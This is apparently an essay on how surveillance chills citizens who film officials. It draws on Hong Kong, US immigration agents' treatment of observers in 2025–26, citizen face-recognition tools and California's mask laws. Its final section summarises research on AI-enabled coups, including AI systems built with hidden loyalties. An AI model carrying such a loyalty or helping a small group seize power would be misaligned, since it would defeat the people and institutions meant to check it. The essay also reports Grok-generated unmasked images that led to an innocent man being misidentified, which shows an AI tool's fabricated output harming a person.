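Posting an opinion is closer to publishing a video. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether reminding people of surveillance made them less willing to speak up. She showed American adults an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State in Iraq. About half of them first read a reminder that the NSA can collect data, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. Elektor reports 255 participants, while Social Science Space (2016) reports 224.

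The reminder mainly discouraged speech among people who thought most others disagreed with them and who accepted surveillance as necessary for national security. This fits Penney's emphasis on conformity, since people who trust the government presumably have less reason to fear unfair punishment. But according to Quartz, participants only said how likely they were to comment, like or share, and a survey answer about an invented post is weak evidence of what someone would do on the street. The experiment also didn't test the effect of face recognition or of a penalty for any particular person.

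Interviews give a better picture of people who have felt watched. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) drew on 32 interviews in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe with opposition politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and civil society leaders, all of whom had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. They described censoring themselves and avoiding people they believed the state was watching. Some of those under surveillance found that others avoided them. Groups lost trust in their own members and found it harder to organise.

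This loss of trust matters for networks of observers, who have to share locations, plan shifts and rely on strangers. When a face search exposes one member, the others may avoid her, even if officials never act against them. The simple model leaves out this effect because each person in it weighs only her own risk.

Murray and colleagues interviewed people who had been watched or thought they had, all of whom were still involved in work to hold their governments to account. The interviews therefore excluded people who had given up entirely and people who had never noticed any surveillance. Physical and digital surveillance usually came together, so nobody could say how much of the fear came from each. Murray and colleagues argue that suspicion alone may be enough to change behaviour, and that people more often adjust what they do than stop altogether. An observer might keep filming but stand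 further back, stop posting or avoid certain agents, and a simple count of recordings would miss much of this.

Murray and colleagues also cite a problem raised by the legal scholar Daniel Solove. Almost nobody can prove what they would have done if they had not been afraid, so requiring that proof would exclude nearly every claim of a chilling effect. But if researchers accept every statement that someone was too afraid to act, anybody can make such a claim. American courts face the same difficulty when they decide who may sue over chilled speech.

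### Hong Kong and the risk of backlash

Many people in Hong Kong feared being identified in 2019, but very large numbers protested anyway. They opposed a bill that would have allowed the city to send suspects to mainland China for trial. Many wore masks, pointed lasers at cameras, and paid cash for metro tickets so their travel cards would not record their trips. In August, protesters cut down several "smart" lampposts that they suspected contained face recognition, which the government denied.

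Early use of force by police did not stop the movement either. Organisers estimated that a million people marched on June 9, while police put the peak at 240,000. On June 12 police fired tear gas and rubber bullets at protesters. Four days later organisers claimed a crowd of nearly two million, while police estimated 338,000. Both sides' estimates rose sharply after the crackdown, though the government's refusal to withdraw the bill completely and the death of a protester the night before the second march probably contributed to the increase.

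The Hong Kong government banned masks at protests in October 2019, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. Thousands of people defied the ban that weekend. Large protests continued for months and faded in 2020, when pandemic restrictions limited gatherings and Beijing imposed a national security law with sentences of up to life in prison. The effects of the law and the pandemic are hard to separate, but identification alone had not stopped the large protests.

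In the model's terms, masks reduced the chance of identification and anger raised the value of taking part. The protesters had also planned to be there, so they could prepare. A bystander like Ana has no mask with her and only seconds to decide whether to record. An observer can prepare, but a mask does not hide her number plate, and she will have to take the mask off to testify.

Hong Kong is not unusual. In May 2013, police in Istanbul used tear gas on a small group trying to save trees in Gezi Park and burned their tents. Within days, protests had spread to much of Turkey. When the political scientist Christian Davenport reviewed decades of research in 2007, he found no consistent effect of repression on dissent. Some studies found that it reduced protest, some that it increased protest, and some that it did neither.

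Backlash of this kind usually needs an event that outsiders can see and condemn, and identification lets officials avoid creating one. It is much harder to rally people around a phone call, a place on a list or ten minutes in a metro police office than around a beating in a park. This is a reason to expect quieter penalties to deter people more reliably than tear gas, although the studies of protest were not designed to compare the two.

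Publicizing retaliation can provoke opposition to it, but it can also spread fear. When a reporter writes about someone who filmed agents and then received a threatening call, some readers will be angry enough to start filming, and others will decide it is not worth the risk. Which group is larger probably depends on whether readers think they would face the risk alone.

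## Observers of US immigration enforcement, 2025 and 2026

People who suspect that officials have penalised them for filming rarely learn how the officials found them. Some people who watched immigration agents in 2025 and 2026 know more, because they filmed the agents filming them and then sued, and the government had to hand over some of its internal records. The best evidence comes from Maine, where DHS began an operation on January 20, 2026 with what it called a target list of 1,400 people.

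### What the observers did

Observers looked for agents, filmed them and told other people where they were. NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) describes a Minneapolis woman, identified only as Emily, who regularly drove around her neighbourhood looking for ICE vehicles and kept whistles to warn people that agents were nearby. In Maine, Elinor Hilton drove to a Home Depot after seeing reports of a possible operation there. Erin Cavallaro, a local school committee member, saw an ICE vehicle outside a coffee shop and followed it to find out which neighbourhood it was going to, so that others could come and watch. Liz McLellan and other residents watched agents near an elementary school bus stop. The three Maine accounts come from the *First Amended Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in a lawsuit that Hilton and three others have brought against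 DHS.

Many of the recordings show arrests. Colleen Fagan, a social worker, filmed a woman screaming for help as agents forced her out of her car. Observers also filmed how agents treated them, so some of the threats described below are on video as well as in the observer's account.

Agents had better grounds for objecting to warnings than to filming, because announcing where an ICE car is going may help someone avoid a lawful arrest, while filming an arrest does not. Many observers did both, which is one reason the two sides describe the same conduct so differently.

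### Three mornings in Maine

Xenia Pantos, the therapist whose spouse got a call about a terrorist watch list, came across agents at about 10 a.m. on January 20. Pantos took photographs from at least ten feet away, spoke to none of the agents and left after about five minutes. While Pantos was there, an agent photographed another observer's number plate. At 3:17 that afternoon a man called Pantos's spouse, Carly Williams, from a blocked number. He asked for her by name, then asked whether anyone else drove her car.

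Nobody saw an agent record Pantos's plate, but a plate search is by far the most likely explanation, because a face search would have produced Pantos's name rather than Williams's. It is unclear how the caller got Williams's mobile number.

Hilton encountered agents the next morning in the Home Depot car park. One began filming her less than a minute after she started filming. Another walked up, held his phone about six inches from her face, then stepped back and kept filming for a minute or two. He asked his colleague which car she had come in. The colleague told Hilton that if she kept coming to such things, she would "be on a domestic terrorist watchlist", and that agents would come to her house that night. When a second observer arrived, an agent called out, "Take a picture of this guy!"

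On January 23, Fagan filmed the woman's arrest from her car without trouble. Later that morning she began filming other agents outside an apartment complex, and two masked men approached with their phones raised. One appeared to film her face and the other her number plate. She asked why they were taking her information. "Cause we have a nice little database," one replied, adding that she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

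A phone camera is the only tool that agents have been shown to use on Hilton and Fagan. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, Hilton and Fagan's lawyers conceded in March that they did not know whether the phones belonged to the agents or the government, or whether anyone had run the images through Mobile Fortify or the plate-scanning app. The government said that at least some of the images were still on the agents' phones, partly because the lawsuit obliged it to preserve them. A face search needs only one good picture, so filming the two at length and at close range looks more like an attempt to intimidate them than to identify them.

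### The record on Carly Williams

On March 16 the judge in the Maine case held a hearing on the observers' request for an emergency order. A government lawyer told him that the agents had acted on their own and against DHS policy. That afternoon Pantos and Williams, who had not yet joined the lawsuit, reached the border crossing at Jackman, Maine, on their way home from an anniversary trip to Quebec.

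An officer took their phones and car keys and held them for about an hour. They had come in Pantos's car, but the officer asked Williams for the registration of her own car, which was at home, and had her describe it and recite the plate number. Williams told Joffe-Block that the officer was looking at a computer screen and seemed to be checking her answers. Neither had had trouble at the border before.

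The couple could only guess at the reason until their lawyers obtained government documents and questioned agents under oath. In the motion they filed on October 2, Protect Democracy's lawyers identify the caller as an agent with the initials J.C. and write that a record he had created on Williams in an investigative database led to the border stop. The public version of the motion blacks out the label he gave her. The lawyers want the court to order changes to her entries in ICM, which is ICE's case management system, and TECS, which border officers use to screen travellers. In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, the trade journalist Kimery (2026) describes how data can pass from ICE's records to border screening.

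If the lawyers are right, J.C. put the label on the wrong person, since Williams owned the car but Pantos had stopped to watch. J.C. could have done all of this without a face search, using only a number plate, a vehicle registry and a keyboard, which shows that an agent needs little technology to penalise an observer.

The motion may also explain why ICE told the court that it had searched its databases and found no entry for Hilton. According to her lawyers, J.C. meant to create a record on her but failed, though he did create records on other observers at the Home Depot for being "professional protestors". But the lawyers could investigate only two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine, so it is hard to know whether J.C. was unusual.

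### Agents who led observers home

Several observers in Maine who followed ICE vehicles found that the agents were leading them to the observers' own homes. Cavallaro realised within a couple of minutes that the agent was leading her home, and the agent began honking when they arrived. Joe Salisbury, who lives in the same town, filmed the car ahead of him as it slowed down outside his home. An agent at McLellan's house told her, "This is a warning. We know you live right here." She arranged for her children to stay elsewhere. ICE later issued a press release with a photograph of her holding up her phone, but has since taken the release down.

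Agents did the same in Minneapolis. One leaned out of a vehicle and shouted to an observer, "Emily, Emily, we're going to take you home!", then read her address from a phone. Emily doesn't know how they found her. She was too frightened to go home and waited in a restaurant for hours. Another observer, Elle, told NPR that officers addressed her by her wife's name. Elle's car is in her wife's name, so the officers had almost certainly looked up the plate.

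The Maine lawyers say these drives had official approval. When one team reported what it was doing with some observers, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home." A witness whom DHS chose to testify on its behalf said that agents who lead observers home are "within their scope and they can do it". The witness also testified that threatening someone with a domestic terrorist label could be an appropriate technique. That seems to conflict with the government's statement to the judge in March that the threats were "empty" and contrary to policy. However, the lawyers chose which testimony to quote, and part of the exchange with the command centre is redacted.

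In June, three months after supervisors told the court they had reminded agents of the policy, an agent led Hilton to the address on her driving licence and stopped in front of the house. The choice of address suggests that the agent had used state licence or vehicle records, though a face match could also have led to them.

### Lost travel privileges in Minneapolis

Nicole Cleland's case has the most direct sign of a face search. On January 10 she was driving behind an ICE agent in the Minneapolis area when he stopped, walked up to her car and addressed her by name. He told her that he had facial recognition technology, according to Biometric Update. Local activists say agents told at least seven US citizens something similar. But the agent could also have got Cleland's name from her number plate, and he might have mentioned facial recognition only to scare her. Three days later, she learned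 by email that she had lost Global Entry and a similar privilege at airport security. The email gave no explanation.

Michael Khalili observed agents around Minneapolis for months. Federal officers repeatedly photographed him and his car and told him to stop. In March, a day after one of these exchanges, he lost his Global Entry status. He got it back after a HuffPost journalist asked about it. No one has shown that officers looked up his face or license plate. Customs and Border Protection runs Global Entry, so if the exchange was the cause, news of it reached that agency within a day. The agency may have had another reason, but it is odd that a reporter's question was enough to restore his status.

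Khalili kept following ICE after he lost Global Entry. In May a state trooper threatened him with a harassment charge for doing so. In June federal prosecutors charged 15 Minnesota activists with conspiring to impede or injure an officer. Khalili noticed that one count concerned following ICE vehicles across state lines on the same day he had received a warning. He told NPR that his wife feared agents would arrest him at home in front of their children, and that he agreed to stop following ICE.

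Pantos and Williams have also stopped observing, according to their lawyers, while Hilton and Fagan do less of it or take precautions. These five are not a representative sample. Plaintiffs have a legal reason to stress how much a threat affected them, but people who give up quietly never appear in a lawsuit or a news story. Those who stopped also had different reasons. Pantos was afraid after a single call, while Khalili put up with photographs and the loss of a travel privilege, and gave up only when prison seemed possible.

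### Demands for account holders' names

DHS has used administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge, to ask technology companies for the names of people who post about agents online. In September 2025, Meta told Sherman Austin that law enforcement wanted information about his Instagram account, which tracks ICE activity, and that the company might have to respond within ten days. Days earlier, he had shared a post naming an ICE agent who was identified partly from a name tag in a photograph. DHS gave "Officer Safety/Doxing" as its reason for the request.

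Austin ran the account openly, but the people behind several accounts that had worked with him on the post were anonymous, and they received subpoenas too. Austin and one of them, under the name J. Doe, asked a court to block the demands, and DHS withdrew both. Steve Loney, an ACLU lawyer who has represented several people in this position, told NPR that DHS had withdrawn every such subpoena he knew of once someone challenged it. The withdrawals kept the account holders anonymous, but they also meant that no judge ruled on whether the demands were lawful. Someone who misses Meta's email or can't find a lawyer within ten days may still lose their anonymity.

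### Assaults and obstruction charges

Some opponents of ICE have been violent. In July 2025 someone shot a law enforcement officer during a protest at an immigration detention centre in Alvarado, Texas. Some people arrested outside Delaney Hall are also accused of assaulting federal officers. Agents who meet hostile strangers every day have reason to worry about being followed, because they can't tell at a glance whether the driver behind them is holding a phone or a gun.

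In the Texas case, courts also punished people who had taken no violent action. Some had helped plan the protest or attended it, and juries found them guilty of conspiracy and material support for terrorism. All the defendants received between 30 and 100 years in prison. One who had not been at the protest got 30 years for moving pamphlets, which prosecutors called a conspiracy to conceal documents. This account comes from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat. Several defendants plan to appeal.

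For ordinary confrontations, prosecutors mostly rely on a law against forcibly assaulting or impeding federal officers. They charged people under it in 2025 at 12 times the rate of the previous year, according to a CNN analysis that Peters cites. CNN found that the vast majority of the cases ended in dismissal, a plea deal or a civil citation. Someone who takes a plea deal usually admits to a crime, so this finding doesn't show that most of the charges were baseless. Joffe-Block reports that many cases against activists ended in dismissal or acquittal. Neither source separates people accused of hitting an officer from people accused of getting in the way, so neither shows how often observers won their cases.

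A failed charge can still deter people, because defendants have to find a lawyer and may wait months for the case to end. The Minnesota conspiracy case could matter more, since a conviction for following ICE vehicles would threaten anyone who observes by car.

### The argument about a database

In January 2026 a DHS official sent a memo asking agents on temporary assignment in Minneapolis to record images, number plates, identification and general information on "agitators, protestors, etc." in a form titled "intel collection non-arrests". CNN revealed the memo later that month. On January 16 Tom Homan, the White House border czar, had told Fox News that he was pushing for a database of people who interfere with or assault ICE officers.

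DHS denied this in a reply that Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, quotes in a letter to the agency: "There is NO database of 'domestic terrorists' run by DHS." On February 10, Todd Lyons, then acting director of ICE, told a House committee, "There is no database for protesters." FedScoop (2026) reported that he was answering a congressman who had brought up the video of Fagan's encounter. Also on February 10, Reuters reported that two ICE officials had described an internal database with protesters' names, photos, locations and number plates. Later that month, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the department about another report that it had ordered intelligence staff to do a "work-up" on people who filmed agents.

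In March the government gave the Maine court its written policy, which forbids DHS staff to target anyone for exercising free speech rights or to keep records of how US citizens exercise them. But the policy makes exceptions, including for records within the scope of authorised law enforcement, so an agent who regards filming as obstruction could believe that keeping a record on an observer complies with it. The judge also noticed that the government's lawyers had been "careful not to affirmatively assert" that no database of observers existed. They said only that the two women then suing were not in one.

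In his April 21 letter to members of Congress, Lyons acknowledged that ICE kept official records on people it had never arrested, but he denied that DHS had a "separate, standalone database" of them. Scarlet Kim, an ACLU lawyer, pointed out that this wording did not rule out keeping the same information in existing systems.

If Williams's lawyers are right about her record, Kim's reading was correct. J.C. put that record in a general investigative system, so ICE could truthfully deny having a protester database while holding a file on someone because her spouse had watched an arrest, and what the agency calls the system makes no difference to the person at the border.

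In a second letter, in May, ICE answered a different question from the one Markey had asked, writing that it doesn't approve additions to the government's terrorist screening list, which several agencies maintain. ICE also wrote that its internal affairs office had passed the complaint about Fagan's encounter to the DHS inspector general, who passed it back. Markey and Frost (2026) complained in July that they still could not tell whether anyone was investigating, and that ICE had not given them the January memo. Fagan's lawyers wrote in October that no agent had faced discipline.

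Secretary Mullin's testimony to Congress in early June about Delaney Hall is the clearest official confirmation that DHS has used face recognition at a protest. Some of the searches may have been justified, given the arrests there. But Mullin began his list of people the department would find and arrest with those who "verbally assault our officers", and insulting an officer is generally legal in the United States.

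Peters's report came out at the end of July. It concludes that there is no single domestic terrorism database, but that ICE can share its records on people it never arrested with other federal agencies, local police and foreign governments that have a "need to know". It also criticises DHS for relying on older privacy reviews of the technology behind Mobile Fortify, which did not cover agents photographing people on the street. The report's findings on the database are based mainly on Lyons's letter and news coverage, so they add little independent evidence. The report is also the work of one party's senior member, as the press release title *Peters Report Finds Trump Administration Has Dismantled Critical Counterterrorism Infrastructure* shows.

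### The evidence by December 2026

Videos show agents filming Hilton and Fagan and threatening them with a list, and the government has not disputed the footage. Lyons and Mullin confirmed that ICE keeps records on people it never arrested and that DHS has used face recognition at a protest. There is more support than in March for the claims that J.C.'s record caused the border stop and that commanders approved the drives to people's homes, but these claims are still one side's account of largely secret evidence. By late October the government had asked the judge to dismiss the case. The *Portland Press Herald* was asking him to unseal the records, and the government's reasons for secrecy were also mostly not public, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026).

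Other lawsuits may fill some of the gaps. The Intercept (2026) sued in June for records of an alleged protester database. The ACLU and the MacArthur Justice Center want documents on retaliation against people who film agents, according to Law360's *ACLU Demands DHS Info On Filming Feds' Retaliation Policies*. A privacy suit from July accuses DHS of secretly collecting data on people who document ICE, as Brett Wilkins (2026) describes in *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers*. In September a Maine man's lawyers publicly named two agents who had allegedly threatened him for observing them, according to The Maine Monitor's *Lawsuit names 2 ICE agents who allegedly threatened observer*. Also that month, Khalili joined the advocacy group Common Cause in a suit seeking a nationwide order. A judge dismissed an ACLU case in September over the treatment of protesters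 and observers in Minnesota, as O'Neal (2026) reported in *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*.

Nobody outside the government knows how many observers have a record like Williams's, or how many have stopped filming. It is also unclear whether a face search identified any of the observers named here. Where evidence suggests how an observer was identified, it was usually by number plate. If most observers were identified this way, banning only face recognition would have protected few of those who drove to the scene.

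## Whether citizens can identify officials in return

Agents in Maine and Minneapolis photographed the people filming them, who often could not tell who the agents were. In principle, those people could have run a face search on the agents too. David Brin, a science fiction writer, argued for this kind of two-way visibility in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, long before face search software was good enough.

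In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book, Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters, and an officer arresting a shoplifter takes great care because she knows strangers may be watching. Brin thinks no law can keep the cameras away, so people can only choose who uses them. He also wonders whether anyone should be able to use software to find one face in a crowd, and whether people would respond by wearing masks.

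The security expert Bruce Schneier thought this argument ignored differences in power. *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (Schneier 2008) gives the example of a police stop. An officer who learns your name can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a secret watch list, while learning the officer's name gives you no comparable power. Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much power they gain from new information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that your exponent is 1 and the officer's is 3. If you both learn twice as much about each other, your power over the officer doubles, while the officer's power over you grows eightfold. Carly Williams's lawyers describe something very like the police stop example when they say that an agent's record on her led to the border stop.

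Schneier still wants cameras pointed at the police. He cites Erik Crespo, a teenager who secretly recorded a New York detective questioning him about a shooting. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective was indicted for perjury.

Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replied that if only the powerful have to be open, the powerful will decide who counts as powerful. He also argued that citizens can pool their influence through campaign groups. That happened in Maine, where lawyers obtained records that Williams could hardly have got alone. But Brin also relied on judges to throw out arrests of people who record the police, which they can't do for penalties that nobody knows about.

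Brin's second city would give everyone the same access as the police. The public has no access to the 200 million images that immigration agents can search, so citizens have had to build their own galleries.

### Galleries of police officers

During the protests of 2020, police leaders in Portland, Oregon, told officers they could tape over their names. Christopher Howell, a self-taught programmer who says police tear-gassed him that June, began building a face recognition tool to identify officers. The New York Times' *Activists Turn Facial Recognition Tools Against the Police* (2020) describes how he found officers' names on city websites, then gathered thousands of pictures from news articles, social media and a site where volunteers matched photographs of officers to names. He trained the software with TensorFlow, a free Google toolkit. The city refused his request for a list of officers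 and their personnel numbers.

The tool could recognise only about 20 per cent of the force. Howell said it had helped a friend confirm one officer's identity but gave no details, so nobody outside the project could judge its accuracy. When Portland banned face recognition by the police and private companies that September, a city lawyer said the ban did not cover individuals. Howell still worried that sharing the tool would be illegal, and he did not release it.

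People who tried this elsewhere also faced arrest or legal threats. In 2019, Hong Kong police arrested Colin Cheung, a protester, after he posted a video about a similar tool. The artist Paolo Cirio put the faces of 4,000 French officers online in 2020 and took them down when the interior minister threatened legal action.

In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald launched a site that gives a Los Angeles police officer's name and badge number when someone uploads a photograph, according to 404 Media's *‘FuckLAPD.com’ Lets Anyone Use Facial Recognition to Instantly Identify Cops*. He wanted to help people identify officers who covered their badges. TRT World's *Face to badge* (2025) reports that the site uses more than 9,000 official headshots, including some of retired officers, for a force of about 8,600. The headshots came from public records, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric tools shift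 from control to resistance*.

False matches are also much rarer than in a search of the federal images. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching 9,000 pictures for someone who is not among them has about a 1 per cent chance of producing a false candidate, provided the photograph is clear and the threshold sensible. But federal agents were working on the same streets that summer, and a gallery of city police would not include them, so a tool that always returns the closest match would give a wrong name for every federal agent searched.

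Techdirt's *Portland's Facial Recognition Ban Won't Stop Private Citizens From Rolling Their Own* (2020) argues that mistakes matter less when citizens make them. Howell's gallery held only local officers, so the worst result would be a misidentified officer, whom Howell had no power to arrest. The point about arrest is fair, but an officer wrongly accused of beating someone could still receive threats.

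### Naming masked immigration agents

ICE agents are harder to identify because no comparable set of official headshots is public. ICEspy, a site run by a former university lecturer, compares uploaded photographs with the LinkedIn profiles of hundreds of ICE employees, according to *Ex-NYU prof's website exposes ICE agents with facial recognition*, an article in the conservative outlet Campus Reform. The operation in Minneapolis alone involved about 3,000 federal officers, so ICEspy's gallery probably lacks most agents. Migrant Insider reports that another site, ICE List, collects photographs and identifying details from the public.

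Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, told Politico in 2025 that he and a group of volunteers had publicly identified at least 20 masked ICE officials. He said his experts could "reveal a face using AI" if at least 35 per cent of it was visible. The legal news site Above the Law quotes the interview, dismisses the claim and says it would not trust the police with this method either. Skinner's figure counts the names his group published, whether or not they were correct.

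An image generator has no information about a hidden mouth and chin, so it fills them in with plausible features. The best match in a face search on the finished picture may therefore be a stranger who resembles the invented face. Police have made a similar mistake. A 2019 Georgetown University study found that American departments had run face searches on edited photographs and artists' sketches.

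This can go wrong, as it did after an ICE agent shot Renee Good. Within hours, people on X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to remove the agent's mask from a still image. In *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved*, Brumfiel (2026) quotes Hany Farid, an expert on digital images, who warned that such tools tend to "hallucinate facial details". The resulting pictures spread with the name Steve Grove, though it is unclear where the name came from.

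Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Missouri and looks like the man in the AI images, woke to find angry strangers attacking his Facebook page. He had never been to Minnesota. Meta then removed his personal account and rejected his appeal, according to *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent in fatal Minneapolis* (Tuquero, 2026). People also targeted the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who shares his name.

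Reporters had correctly named Jonathan Ross by the day after the shooting. Kristi Noem and Vice President JD Vance had both mentioned that a car had dragged the agent the previous June, and a court filing about that incident named Ross. Grove had nothing to do with law enforcement, so Techdirt's worst case understated the risk of searches that can match anyone with a picture online.

### Masks, doxxing and app removals

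Officials defend masks mainly as protection against doxxing, which usually means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can harass them. In November 2025, when the Justice Department sued California over its mask law, it said federal officers faced harassment, doxxing and violence on an unprecedented scale. Campus Reform reported a 700 per cent rise in assaults on ICE officers. It is unclear from that percentage how many assaults there were or how many followed the publication of a name. More arrests would also tend to lead to more assaults, even if each arrest were no more dangerous than before.

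The dispute is hard to settle partly because people use "doxxing" for very different acts. Someone filing a complaint about an officer may well need his name, but has no use for the address of his children's school. A video of an arrest on a public street usually contains neither, yet DHS officials have called posting one doxxing too. OpenOversight, a database of police officers that activists in Chicago started in 2016, tried to identify officers without exposing their private lives. It asked the public for photographs, names and badge numbers, and its lead developer said she did not want people following officers to playgrounds. Journalists used it to identify officers who had hit protesters with batons in 2020.

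Some politicians wanted more secrecy about officers' identities. Senator James Lankford said ICE agents "don't deserve to be hunted online by activists using AI". Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill in 2025 to make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name in order to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation.

The government also pressured technology companies. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app on which people reported sightings of immigration agents, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. Google removed similar apps. Americans can normally install iPhone apps only from Apple's store, so Apple's decision alone stopped new downloads. ICEBlock's developer sued that December, arguing that officials had unlawfully pressured Apple.

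An agent's current location could help an attacker or someone trying to avoid a lawful arrest. But Apple also removed Eyes Up, which stored videos of immigration arrests as possible evidence. An old video is far less useful for finding an agent, so the safety argument for removing it is much weaker.

### California's mask and identification laws

California passed two laws in September 2025, after masked agents carried out raids in Los Angeles. The No Secret Police Act banned most face coverings for officers on duty but exempted state police. The No Vigilantes Act required officers out of uniform to display their agency and either a name or a badge number during planned arrests and crowd control. Exceptions included undercover work, tactical teams and emergencies. An officer who knowingly broke the rule could face a misdemeanour charge.

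The federal government sued before either law took effect. In February 2026 Judge Christina Snyder blocked the mask ban because it exempted state police and so probably discriminated against federal officers, but she let the identification rule stand, according to Bloomberg Law's *ICE Can Wear Masks In State, Judge Rules* (2026). She also found that agents could do their jobs without masks. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the ban, told CalMatters that the ruling was "a huge win", since he could presumably fix the problem by including state police.

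The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals made that unlikely to work. Its April opinion on the identification rule, *United States of America v. State of California* (FindLaw), holds that a state may not directly regulate the federal government's operations, even if it applies the same rule to its own officers and the burden is slight. A state may perhaps make federal agents follow ordinary traffic rules, because those apply to everyone, but a rule about how police identify themselves applies only to governments. The judges considered it irrelevant whether agents needed anonymity and declined to weigh California's public safety concerns.

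On October 14, a panel of the court again ruled unanimously against the identification rule (McMorris, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks ICE ID Requirement as California Mask Ban Remains*). On November 17, Snyder permanently barred California from enforcing both laws against federal agents (Velie, 2026, *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*; Phillips, 2026, *Federal judge bars California from enforcing mask ban against federal agents*). Los Angeles County also passed a mask ban, but the same reasoning would probably defeat it.

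### What each side can do with a name

Even if agents worked unmasked, the two sides would still be far apart.

| | Federal immigration agents | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery | About 200 million images from government records | About 9,000 Los Angeles police headshots, or hundreds of LinkedIn profiles for ICE |
| Power to obtain data | Vehicle and border records, and subpoenas without a judge | Records requests that an agency can refuse, or court orders during a lawsuit |
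| Ability to punish | Arrest, border checks, loss of travel privileges | Publicity, complaints and lawsuits |
| Protection from error | Police may arrest the wrong person, or an agency may list someone who never finds out | An employer can clear an officer, but someone like Grove has to clear himself |

The second and third rows matter most, because better software could help citizens search a gallery but would not give them a vehicle registry or the power to stop anyone at a border. The public learned Ross's name within about a day, but no charge had followed by early December. The agent who allegedly created the record on Williams is still known publicly only as J.C.

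Knowing an official's name still has some value. Good's family could sue Ross personally because they knew who he was. McMorris points out that someone stopped by a masked agent may have no name or badge number to give a lawyer. Citizen-run face recognition might occasionally supply a name, most plausibly for a local officer whose official photograph is public. It is least reliable for masked federal agents, whom people most want to identify.

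### Badge numbers as a middle course

Officers have good reason to want some privacy. Some have been attacked, as in the Alvarado shooting, and a stranger who knows an agent's name can often buy a home address from a data broker. But someone an agent has injured needs to know whom to complain about, and that need is much stronger than a passer-by's interest in the name of an agent standing in a car park.

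A large, readable badge number could serve both interests fairly well. A witness can film it without learning where the officer lives, and an investigator can look up the name. Nobody has to guess the officer's identity from a face, so an unrelated person, such as a gun shop owner in another state, is not at risk of being misidentified. Several recordings of the same number could also reveal a pattern in an officer's conduct, as complaint files did for the Christopher Commission. California's identification law would have accepted a number instead of a name, and it did not itself forbid masks.

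The weakness of personnel numbers is that somebody has to look them up. Portland's police said people could use the numbers to file complaints, but the city would not give Howell the list matching them to names. DHS refused to name the agent who shot Good, and it might have been just as unwilling to identify him from a number. The system would work better if an independent body held the list and had to give investigators the name after a credible complaint about force. Officers would also need to face a penalty for covering their numbers, since Simon Harwood displayed no number when he pushed Ian Tomlinson.

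After the California rulings, states probably cannot impose such a system on federal agents, but Congress could. It passed a similar law in 2021, which requires federal officers responding to civil disturbances to display their agency and a name or other unique identifier, with exceptions for undercover work and for officers who don't normally wear uniforms. An ordinary immigration arrest is not a civil disturbance, so the law does not help most people who film these arrests.

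## How the loss of citizen monitoring could help concentrate power

When an observer in Maine stops filming, a few immigration agents are watched less closely. Power concentration happens on a much larger scale, when a small group gains control over important decisions without effective checks by others. Researchers who study how AI could concentrate power have written mainly about armies, jobs and elections, and much less about citizens filming officials. But they share a premise about why rulers have had to tolerate checks, which helps show what losing citizen monitoring might lead to.

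### Why rulers have needed so many people

Rulers need other people to collect taxes, guard prisons and, in the worst case, shoot at crowds. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or talk to a reporter. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that even dictators depend on others in this way, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would reduce that dependence.

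East Germany shows how many people a government once needed just to watch its population. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of about 16.4 million, or one for every 180 residents. Between 170,000 and 190,000 informers also reported to it. Employees and informers together made up about one in 60 residents.

Even the Stasi could not watch everyone closely. If all its employees had spent a 40-hour week only on surveillance, each resident would have received about 13 minutes of attention that week. But many employees guarded buildings, checked passports or worked on spying abroad.

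At Stanley's estimate of 10 cents to analyse an hour of video, a government could use software to process an hour of footage a day for each of 16.4 million people for about $600 million a year. Paying 91,000 employees, the size of the Stasi's staff, $60,000 a year each would cost about $5.5 billion a year. The comparison leaves out cameras and storage, and software can't arrest anyone or hear the private conversations that informers heard in friends' homes. But a government that only wants to know who was standing near an arrest no longer needs a staff anywhere near that large, and a smaller staff has fewer people who might leak information or refuse orders.

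### Where people with cameras fit in the theories

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could demand military AI that obeys him rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later buys. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking. Bystanders can do little about any of these directly, since they can't film a hidden loyalty, for example.

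Citizens' recordings could do more about a slower seizure of power, in which an elected leader wears down courts and opponents over several years. The leader still needs the cooperation of judges, soldiers and voters who might see a video and object. But recording becomes less effective as machines replace officers. An officer who notices a bystander filming may hold back because he could lose his job, whereas video of a drone can only put pressure on whoever commands it.

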